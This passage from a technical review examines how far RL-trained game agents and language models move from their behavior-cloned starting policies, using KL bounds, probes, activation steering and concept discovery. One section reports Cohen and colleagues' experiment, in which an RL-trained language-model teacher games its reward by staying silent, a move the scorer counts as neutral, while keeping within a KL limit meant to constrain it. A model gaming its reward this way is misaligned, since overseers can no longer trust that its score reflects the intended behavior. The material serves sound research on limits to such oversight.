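| Clone's rate | Smallest distance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.0 nats |
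| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.1 nats |

The bound is most useful for ruling out new skills. If an RL policy is only 2 nats per game from its clone, any behavior that appears in 90 percent of the RL policy's games must already appear in at least 7 percent of the clone's. Sampling twenty or thirty of the clone's games would probably reveal it.

A large distance is much weaker evidence. The 50 nats in the earlier example came entirely from shifts between two moves that the clone already played often.

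Averaging over decisions can also make a new skill easy to miss. A total distance of eight nats over 1,000 decisions is 0.008 nats per decision, which looks negligible, but the total is enough to make a one-in-10,000 behavior routine.

### Best-of-*n* as a yardstick

Best-of-*n* selection gives these distances a scale. Rank everything the clone might produce from worst to best, and let *u* be the position of an output on a scale from 0 to 1. The clone's own outputs are spread evenly over the scale, while the best of *n* has density *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives a distance from the clone of

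ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 1,024, this is 5.9 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is an upper limit, though many papers treated it as exact. If the clone has two equally likely outputs, selection can at most make the better one certain, so the distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.7 nats, however large *n* is. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so rare that the *n* samples are unlikely to include duplicates.

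*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the result and gave a limit of *n* − 1 − ln *n* for the opposite direction, which is 1,016 nats for *n* = 1,024. Selection adds few outputs that were very improbable under the clone, but it almost eliminates the clone's worse outputs.

How far selection can move a policy from the clone depends on whether the judge chooses among individual moves or complete games. Choosing the better of two candidate moves at every decision can shift the policy by up to 0.19 nats each time, or 193 nats over 1,000 decisions. Reaching 50 nats by choosing among complete games would take about 10²² games. If an RL policy is 50 nats from the clone, mild selection at each move could therefore produce a policy equally far away, but selection among complete games could not in practice. The two policies could still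 differ, since policies can be equally far from the clone in different directions.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty on distance

Many RL methods build the distance into the training objective. For a single decision, they maximize

expected reward − β · KL(RL‖clone),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must not change the objective. This requires *r*(*a*) − β ln[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)] to be the same for every action, so

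π(*a*) = π₀(*a*) · exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. In a longer game, the value of the action takes the place of *r*, counting later rewards and later penalties.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update. The clone is the prior, the exponential factor is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward outputs, which helps explain why unpenalized RL often loses variety.

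Every solution of this kind multiplies each of the clone's probabilities by a positive factor, so it is formally a reweighting of the clone. This description excludes almost no policies, because unrestricted weights can reproduce any RL policy, and a reward of β ln[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)] would produce exactly those weights. The size of the factor is therefore more informative than its existence. The table shows how often the best policy plays a move with reward 1 when all other moves have reward 0.

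| β | Clone plays the move 30% of the time | Clone plays it 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 69% |

With β = 0.5, RL can make an ordinary move the most likely choice but leaves a one-in-10,000 move almost as rare as before. It can make both moves common with β = 0.1. The choice of β therefore partly determines, before training begins, whether RL can do more than sharpen what the agent imitated.

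The penalty also limits the distance that a researcher will later measure. The best policy's expected reward, minus its penalty, must be at least the clone's expected reward, so its distance from the clone cannot exceed its gain in expected reward divided by β. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the gain is at most 2. A β of 0.1 then keeps the best policy within 20 nats per game of the clone, whatever the game requires. Finding such an agent close to its clone therefore doesn't show that it needed only a small change. Training several agents with different values of β and plotting strength against distance would be more informative.

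In practice, RL may stop well short of this optimum, because the network may be unable to represent it or training may not reach it. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves that a policy's shortfall in the penalized objective equals β times its KL divergence from the best policy, summed over the decisions in its own games. Penalized RL therefore amounts to moving the policy towards a particular reweighted version of the clone.

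### AlphaStar

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, with a penalty of this kind, and the program reached the highest league of human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained its three clones, one for each race, on 971,000 replays and then on 16,000 games won by strong players.

RL began from the clones' weights and ran for 44 days. The main agents played against themselves, earlier agents and "exploiters", whose task was to find weaknesses in the others. Throughout training, each agent received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from the clone's.

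The researchers also recorded a strategy statistic for each human game, consisting of the player's first 20 buildings and units and a summary of everything they made. During RL, the main agents sometimes received one of these statistics and an extra reward for following it.

Both methods were meant to help with exploration. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more games if it tries air units and handles them badly, so RL discourages the change. Using air units well takes a precise series of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce. A penalty for diverging from the cloned policy keeps the agent trying human ways of using air units until it has learned to win with them.

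Vinyals and colleagues tested the agents anonymously against people on Battle.net, the game's online service.

| Race | Clone's rating | Rating after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 |
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 |

The clones' average rating was 3,699, higher than 84 percent of ranked players, and the final agents were rated higher than 99.8 percent. These ratings are on a different scale from those in *AlphaStar Unplugged*.

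A gain this large does not require a large distance. On Vinyals and colleagues' rating model, a clone rated 3,699 would win roughly one game in 60,000 against an opponent rated about 6,050, the final agents' average. The model may be inaccurate for such lopsided matches, but if it is accurate, going from one win in 60,000 to one in two takes at least 4.8 nats per game, by the event bound. Spread over 1,000 decisions, that minimum is less than 0.005 nats per decision. The real agents probably moved much further, but the paper does not report their distance from the clones.

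The researchers ran an ablation, training agents with parts of the method removed, to separate the effects of the different uses of human data. This experiment was smaller, with one map, only Protoss players and a shorter RL run. On its rating scale, a bot that never acts has 0 and the strongest built-in bot listed has 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Clone without RL | 936 |
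| RL starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategy statistics as well | 1,540 |

RL that started from the clone gained 84 points without a penalty for moving away from it, and 464 with the penalty. The agent that stayed closer to the clone was the stronger one in this experiment, so a small distance doesn't imply a small gain. Similarly, in Minecraft, VPT's agent progressed much further when a penalty kept it near its clone.

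The ablation does not show exactly why the penalty helped. The penalty may have preserved skills that the agent needed later. It may also have kept the opponents varied, since the agents trained against one another and earlier versions of themselves. The choice of test opponents may also have favored human-like agents, because some of the opponents were trained to follow chosen strategies from human play. The penalized agents probably ended up closer to the clone, but this is an inference, because the researchers varied the penalty and not the distance itself.

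### When the clone is too weak to stay near

How much it helps to stay close to the clone probably depends on how well the clone plays. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) followed AlphaStar's approach with far less computing power and a smaller network. Their clone had trouble against human players in the Platinum league, while AlphaStar's clones had reached Diamond, the next league up. Han and colleagues concluded that holding their main agent near this clone kept it from improving efficiently.

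They added a second penalty, which kept the agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier. It applied only during the first four minutes of each game. The penalty was KL(earlier version‖current version), the direction that mainly discourages dropping old behavior. In the main 57-day run, they switched it on for the last 15 days, and the agent improved noticeably faster. Separate week-long runs also produced much stronger agents with it than without it.

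A moving reference like this lets an agent move far from its clone in small steps. The KL divergences of the separate steps do not limit the total because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality. To find out what RL added since imitation, a researcher has to compare the final agent directly with the original clone.

Of the three RL agents in the small StarCraft II study mentioned above, the one trained without a KL penalty developed the most unusual strategy. The missing penalty is only a probable explanation, because the study had one agent per condition.

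### Search that stays close to the clone

Search can also balance playing strength against distance from a cloned policy, without further training. Tree search, as in AlphaGo, does this implicitly because its visit counts approximately maximize expected value minus a penalty on KL(clone‖search). The exploration constant *c* sets the weight of the penalty. Jacob and colleagues varied *c* with 50 simulations per move and measured how often the search's first choice matched the human's move.

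| Moves to predict | Clone alone | *c* = 10 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

Moving a short way from the clone made the program stronger and improved its match to the players the clone imitated, but moving further eventually made the match worse. Some of the distance from a clone may therefore come from correcting the clone's errors in modeling its players.

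Jacob and colleagues wrote a search algorithm for Diplomacy that penalizes divergence from the cloned policy by λ · KL(search‖clone). At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against six copies of the clone. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent more than search without the penalty and predicted human orders better. Two earlier agents trained with RL matched human orders only 29.1 and 37.8 percent of the time.

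The chess, Go and Diplomacy clones kept the same weights, so these gains came from search rather than from a skill that training had added to the network. A program that is close to its clone can still be much stronger because of search, sharpening or a new skill, and the distance alone does not show which.

### Why RL tends to stay nearby

An RL policy may end up near the cloned policy it started from even without a penalty for moving away. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that RL favors the solutions closest to its starting point because it learns from the policy's own attempts. Imitating outside examples can pull a policy towards any solution the examples contain.

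When rewards are 0 or 1 and a policy succeeds with probability *s*, keeping only its successes produces the closest policy that always succeeds, measured by KL(new‖old). The distance is −ln *s*, or 4.6 nats for a success rate of one in 100 and 9.2 nats for one in 10,000. The paper then proves that, under certain conditions, RL converges to this closest policy. One condition is that the set of possible policies is convex, which generally isn't true for neural networks, so the experiments carry more weight than the proof.

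Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. When models did equally well on the new task, those trained with RL kept far more of their earlier abilities than those trained by imitation. The RL runs used no KL penalty.

To find out why, the researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own attempts and two from fixed examples, and one method of each kind also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own attempts moved less and forgot less, whether or not they used wrong answers. One of them was a form of rejection fine-tuning, as it only imitated the model's current successes. Simulations and experiments in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also support the explanation that learning from the model's own attempts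 reduces forgetting. Imitating data generated only by the initial model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but refreshing the data at every pass through the training set reduced it substantially.

This bias towards nearby solutions does not rule out new skills, since the nearest successful policy may itself be far from the clone. But the bias makes a small distance likely wherever the clone already succeeds occasionally, and RL will tend to produce a familiar strategy rather than an unfamiliar one that earns the same reward.

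### Forgetting as a policy drifts

In the same experiments, distance also predicted how much a model forgot. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much of its ability to recognize clothes it lost. KL(old‖new), measured on the digits alone, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across training methods. KL(new‖old) accounted for 93 percent, and measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58 percent. In the language models, KL(old‖new) accounted for 71 percent.

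Training the network to imitate the set of correct digit labels closest to its original predictions caused even less forgetting than RL did. So how far the network moves from those predictions seems to matter more than whether it was trained with RL or imitation.

None of these experiments used a game agent. When a language model is trained on mathematics, its other abilities lie outside the training task, but a chess agent's openings and endgames both affect whether it wins. RL therefore puts some pressure on the agent to keep these skills. That pressure is weaker for skills that rarely decide a game or that matter only against opponents missing from training. A researcher can look for lost skills by measuring KL(clone‖RL) in the clone's own games and then testing both policies in the positions where it is largest.

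### Close to the clone but unlike a human

A policy that stays close to its clone can still behave in ways that no human would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues give a simple example in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). Suppose humans never take some action, but a clone trained on them takes it with probability 0.001 because it has not seen enough data to rule the action out. The clone is very close to the humans, and an RL policy identical to the clone has a distance of zero from it. Yet KL(RL‖human) is infinite, because the RL policy sometimes takes an action that humans never take.

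The problem grows in unfamiliar situations, where a careful imitator has to spread its probability widely. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealized imitator, a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a limited KL divergence of the imitator. This policy starts seeking reward only after an event that has never happened before. The limit depends on how complicated the event and the goal are to describe, not on how long the policy continues afterwards. Because the imitator can't exclude simple behavior in a new situation, the switch adds to the KL divergence once, and continuing afterwards adds little more.

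Their experiment used a language model, Mixtral, in a conversation between a teacher and a student. RL trained the teacher to draw cheerful replies from the student, while limiting its total distance from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the program scoring the replies counted silence as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the distance came from the first few silences, after which silence was also likely under the original model. With 10 nats, the teacher also tended towards silence but could not keep it up as reliably.

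A distance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly stayed silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." When asked to compare transcripts, another language model preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time.

When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total limit, the distance per word fell, but silent replies were at least as frequent. They conclude that developers should monitor the total distance instead of the average per word. The same would apply to a game agent that uses a few unlikely moves to steer play into unusual positions.

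## What the cloned network knows but does not play

All the tests above use a network's output (the moves it makes and the probabilities it gives them). To get from a position to those probabilities, the network calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. These may contain latent competence, meaning knowledge or ability the clone does not show in ordinary play.

A network trained to imitate weak players can learn more than its moves show. Suppose the network is given a chess game as a list of moves and has to predict the next one. It must track where the pieces are, or it will often predict illegal moves. Estimating how good the players are also helps, because beginners leave pieces undefended far more often than experts do. If the training games include both, the network has to predict expert moves in some games and beginner moves in others. In a beginners' game, it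 makes little use of its ability to find the expert's move.

This argument is weaker for a clone that has only seen weak players. If a third of them find the best move in some position, an accurate clone gives that move a probability of about a third, so its output already reflects what it knows about the move. If almost none of them find it, training does little to teach the network that move.

A cloned network may have knowledge that it does not use in play, which makes it harder to distinguish sharpening from a new skill. For example, a clone might lose an endgame in all of its 1,000 attempts, then win it reliably after a short RL run. The working definition counts this as a new skill, even if RL only taught the network to use what it already knew. Tests of the network itself can help show how much RL had to add.

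### Reading the board from the activations

The most common of these tests is the linear probe:

1. Run the frozen clone on many recorded games and save the activations at one layer after each move.
2. Label each set of activations with the quantity of interest, such as which piece stands on e4.
3. Train a linear model to predict the label. It computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities.
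4. Measure its accuracy on new games, and compare it with a probe trained on a baseline, usually the same network with random weights.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello, a game in which players place discs to trap and flip their opponent's. Their network saw only lists of moves, never the board. After it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, the next move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. In another run, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it. The error rate was still 0.02 percent, so memorized games can't explain the result.

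A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty did poorly on this network. A probe with one extra layer did very well, but a probe that powerful might compute the board from the moves by itself. This is unlikely, because the same probe did badly on a network with random weights.

The linear probe's failure was also misleading. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network using the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" and "white". Accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 percent. The network already held the information in a simple form, so a failed probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

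Chess gives similar results. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks to read 16 million human games from Lichess one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. Karvonen trained probes to read the contents of each square and to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050.

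| What the probe reads | Trained network | Random weights | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello discs by color, linear probe | 79.6% | 72.4% | 26% |
| Othello discs by color, probe with an extra layer | 98.3% | 73.8% | 94% |
| Chess pieces, linear probe | 99.6% | 74.7% | 98% |
| Strength of a chess player, linear probe | 90.5% | 69.3% | 69% |

The last column matters most, because a probe can score about 70 percent on a network that has learned nothing. Many squares are easy to guess because they are empty or hold a piece that has not moved. When *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) removed these easy cases from a chess test, the probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed pieces and false alarms, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

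### A position is not a plan

An accurate board probe is not evidence of hidden playing strength. Tracking the board may take little computation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the Othello board even from a single-layer network. The training games in Li and colleagues' main experiment were random, so they contained no strategy to learn, yet the network tracked the board better than another they trained on championship games, where the best probe got 9.4 percent of squares wrong. The championship network did have far fewer games to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

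A more relevant probe would look for the better move that the player did not choose. The researcher would collect positions where a human blundered, label each with a strong engine's best move, and train the probe to pick that move from the clone's activations. If the probe picked it 45 percent of the time, while the clone ranked it first only 25 percent of the time, the activations would seem to contain information about good moves that the clone does not use when choosing a move.

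The probe could also have learned some chess from the engine's answers, for example that captures are often right. A network trained on random legal games, like Li and colleagues', would make a good baseline. It tracks the pieces, but its training games contain no strategy, so any advantage the clone has over it should come from what the human players knew.

### Changing the activations

A network may contain information that it never uses. To find out, researchers change the activations and see whether the moves change to match. The usual edit is

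*x*′ = *x* + α*v*,

where *x* is the list of activations at a layer, *v* is a direction found by a probe, such as "my pawn on c2", and α sets the size of the change.

Nanda and colleagues flipped single discs in the Othello network's record of the board, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. In 5,000 chess positions, Karvonen edited the network's record to delete the piece it was about to move. This raised the share of the larger network's sampled moves that were legal without that piece from 41 to 92 percent. Both networks evidently choose moves using the board record that the probes read.

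Networks that represent the board internally may not use that representation for every move. In positions late in an Othello game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network probably has a shortcut for nearly full boards. Editing its internal board still changed its moves in these positions, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

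### Raising the estimate of a player's skill

Karvonen's test of the skill estimate is more informative about latent competence. Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, which gave a direction from weak play to strong play. Karvonen then added this direction to the activations throughout new games against the lowest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. Each figure in the table covers 5,000 games, with a draw worth half a win.

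| Network and starting position | No change | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

There is good evidence that the larger network had latent competence. After 20 random moves, it scored 2.6 times as much with the skill direction as without it, although its weights encoded no new chess knowledge. Games that open with random moves look like games between very weak players, and Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4 percent of them as low skill, so the network had probably been imitating how weak players would continue.

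From a normal start, the larger network gained only 2.7 points. Karvonen suggests there was little room to improve, because the average rating in the training games was 1,690, already higher than the network could play. If RL raised the same network from 70 to 95 percent in games with a normal start, a mistaken estimate of the players' skill would explain very little of the gain. It could explain much more of a gain measured from strange positions, where RL might only have taught the network to stop imitating weak players. Adding the skill direction to the clone before comparing it with the RL policy would control for this.

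Karvonen tried several sizes of change and several sets of layers and reported the best results, which favors the method slightly. The drop to 11.9 percent is less informative than the gains, because many changes would make a chess program play worse. It is also hard to tell how much of the network's normal strength the edit restored after random moves, since those moves may leave one side far ahead.

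### Asking for a high rating or a win

If the clone received each player's rating during training, a researcher can simply ask it for stronger play. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a chess model called Allie that works this way. Allie learns one vector for weak play and one for strong play. For a player rated *k*, its input includes the mixture

γ · *e*(weak) + (1 − γ) · *e*(strong), with γ = (3000 − *k*)/2500.

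A rating of 500 gives the weak vector alone, 3000 gives the strong vector alone, and 1750 gives half of each. If every rating had its own symbol, the model would have few games to learn from at each one, and the symbols would not indicate that 1500 and 1505 are almost the same.

The test is to run such a clone at its usual rating setting and at a high one, and see how much of RL's gain the higher rating recovers. Unlike a lower sampling temperature, a higher rating can change which move the clone ranks first. It can also change the results of the earlier tests, because a move with a prior probability of 0.0001 at a rating of 1500 might have a probability of 0.05 at 2500. In that case, RL may only have moved the policy towards the play of stronger people in the data.

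The highest useful setting depends on how well the clone imitates its best players, and clones of strong players usually play worse than they do. A rating of 3250 gives γ = −0.1 in the formula, but the model has few if any training games at that setting to learn from.

Conditioning the clone on a win is less promising, and it did not help Mathieu and colleagues' StarCraft clone. A label that gives little information about which moves are good can have no effect on a clone's play, so this kind of failure doesn't show that the clone lacks the ability.

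### Bringing an ability out with a little training

Another test is to train the clone briefly on examples of the behavior and measure how many it takes to learn it. If the clone learns from 100 examples, but a network without the imitation training takes 100,000, then imitation had already taught the clone most of what the behavior requires. The test positions must be new, and plotting success against the number of examples helps because there is no natural cutoff.

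*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, using chess puzzles and language models from the GPT-4 family. Their training text had included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so they had already imitated chess moves. The researchers trained a small model on the correct first moves of 50,000 puzzles. This "teacher" then answered another 50,000 puzzles, and a larger "student" learned from its answers, including the wrong ones. A second copy of the larger model learned from correct answers, to show what it could achieve. The measure was

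(student − teacher) / (copy trained on correct answers − teacher).

This share could exceed 40 percent when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. It was close to zero with the smallest teachers, and for a given teacher it fell as the student got larger. Some students of much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved without any puzzle training, so retraining can suppress an ability as well as bring it out. Passing the answers through two models of intermediate size, with new puzzles each time, gave better results, especially for the larger students.

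A student that beats its teacher probably draws on something from its earlier training. But it may also be averaging out the teacher's scattered mistakes, much as a low-temperature clone averages out the mistakes of many players. The retraining also took about 7,800 updates (five passes through 50,000 puzzles in batches of 32), enough to teach a model a good deal about puzzles that it did not know before. The experiment is better evidence that weak supervision can bring out strong play than that a few examples can.

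### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Probes of networks trained by RL alone provide a comparison. AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and other games, learned entirely from self-play. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed its network for human chess concepts at many points during training. They used a program to calculate the value of each concept in positions from 100,000 human games. Some concepts were simple, such as having both bishops, while others came from Stockfish's scoring of threats, king safety or the whole position.

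For each concept, they trained a linear probe at every layer and every saved stage of training, penalizing large weights so that each probe relied on few activations. As controls, they trained probes directly on AlphaZero's input board, to measure what the network's computation adds, and trained others to predict random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit just anything.

Many concepts became readable around 32,000 steps into the million-step training run, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. By 64,000 steps, a probe at the tenth layer explained more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The network also represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so it had learned to look at least one move ahead without search. A second training run gave very similar results.

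AlphaZero developed these concepts without seeing any human games, so if a probe finds king safety in an RL policy that began as a clone, the concept could have come from imitation or from RL. Probing the clone before RL and at regular intervals afterwards would help show which. If a probe can already read a concept easily before RL, the concept was available for RL to use. If the concept becomes readable only later, RL either built it or made it easier to read. The information was in a sense always there, because every concept is a function of the board the network receives.

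A low probe score is hard to interpret here too. Some concepts, such as threats, were harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers than from its earlier ones, perhaps because the network had already used them. McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the estimate was more favorable to White, White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network has to evaluate positions in the middle of an exchange, while Stockfish uses search to resolve the exchange. The probe's largest errors therefore reflected this difference between the programs rather than something AlphaZero had failed to learn.

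### AlphaZero concepts missing from human games

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ones that people might not have. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve something that AlphaZero learned late. In each position, AlphaZero's search supplied the line of play that it preferred and some inferior lines. A concept was a direction *v* in the activations that satisfied

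*v* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*(inferior line)

at every step, where *z* stands for the activations. Among the directions that met this condition, the method chose the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

Directions found this way may be trivial, so the researchers applied two filters. The first checked whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20 percent of positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

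They then checked for novelty by running 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network. At one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games spanned 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games, for every number they tried. This removed another 27.1 percent of the concepts.

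An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also tested whether AlphaZero uses directions found in a similar way. Pushing the network's activations towards the direction for a known strategic theme helped it solve more puzzles on that theme. The directions that identified their theme most accurately helped most.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the new concepts. They attempted puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

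| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters' score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3. If scores on the 10 concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and note that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more counterintuitive moves. A second group that studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out.

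The novelty filter shows that a concept is poorly represented in a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network processes them. But people may know an idea they rarely play, and a clone may have learned it from a few games outside the sample. To test what RL added to a clone, a researcher could use the clone as the student. If the clone learned a concept no faster than a comparable network without the imitation training, RL probably had to build most of that concept.

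Fast learning would be weaker evidence that the clone already had the concept. The student in Schut and colleagues' study needed only 50 passes through a small set of positions to reach a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play. The researchers chose that student because it did not play the concept's moves. It may already have had some of the necessary knowledge, but it was also learning from a much stronger player's move probabilities, which are far more informative than wins and losses.

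### Features that RL changed in a language model

The most direct comparison of a network before and after RL comes from language models. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models with RL on mathematics problems. They analyzed the models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from the original model and 12 later stages of RL, so that each feature meant the same thing at every stage.

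RL strongly changed only about ten of the 12,288 features. The ones it strengthened mostly marked arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the formatting of answers. Du and colleagues then added these features' directions to the original model's activations, without any RL. In the table, the strict score counts only correct answers in the required format, while the lenient score counts correct answers in any format.

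| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

RL and adding the features each more than tripled the model's success by the strict score. Most of that gain was in formatting, as the lenient scores barely differ. The abstract's claim that steering recovers around 80 percent of RL's gain refers to these features, so it is weak evidence about mathematical ability. Longer training did improve the model's mathematics, raising the lenient score from 30.0 to 40.8 percent.

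For a related model, Du and colleagues selected 29 school-level problems that the RL version got right and the original got wrong when it always chose its most probable next word. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original solved all 29 at least once. By the pass@k test, RL had made existing successes more frequent. But the original solved these problems in 23.5 percent of single attempts on average, so most were well within its reach. The result is weak evidence about problems that the original almost never solves.

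Du and colleagues also identified a group of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from an RL model lowered its lenient score on one set of problems from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. The arithmetic features therefore contributed to the RL model's score, but holding them at a high level in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 points from RL.

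This is consistent with the result for the 29 problems. The arithmetic features stayed active while the RL model wrote an answer but faded in the original model. To solve a problem, a model has to use the right features at the right steps, and adding the same direction at every step can't supply that timing. Karvonen's skill direction was better suited to this kind of edit because a player's strength stays roughly the same throughout a game. When adding a direction fails, the model may lack the ability, or the ability may depend on a sequence of steps that no single direction can reproduce.

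A few worked examples in the prompt did much more. On the GSM8K set of school-level problems, they raised the original model's score from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for the RL model without examples. On the harder MATH-500 set, they raised it from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for the RL model. Examples recovered 97 percent of RL's gain on the easier problems and 36 percent on the harder ones. The rest of the gain on the harder problems could be a new skill, or an ability the original model already had that these examples did not bring out.

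## Tracing new behavior to its parts under controlled training data

The tests so far try to infer what a network had learned before RL by examining the network. If researchers know everything it imitated and can check every step it takes, they can more directly determine whether a behavior was already in the training data, whether RL assembled it from parts in the data, or whether it is an invalid step that happened to work. Nobody can list every skill in millions of human games, so the clearest experiments use artificial puzzles, with a language model in place of the game agent.

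### A puzzle with known training data

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. Each of the puzzle's 20 letters can expand into one to three fixed strings. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. A contraction reverses an expansion, so *nd* can turn back into *q*.

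A program generated the training data by starting from random strings and applying 5 to 50 random steps to each, without working toward a goal. Each step was a single expansion or contraction, so no step applied two rules at once. The network learned to predict these records, much as a clone learns to predict recorded moves.

For the RL stage, the program expanded a single letter several times, and the network had to contract the result back to that letter. For example, the network could write *ndiq* → *qiq* → *qs* → *a*. The reward was 1 if each step began where the previous one ended and the last step gave the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules.

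Each answer also had a limit of 256 tokens. At level 1, a solution in single steps fits within the limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, and at level 5 it is four steps too long, so the network has to find a shorter solution. RL used only problems from levels 1 to 3.

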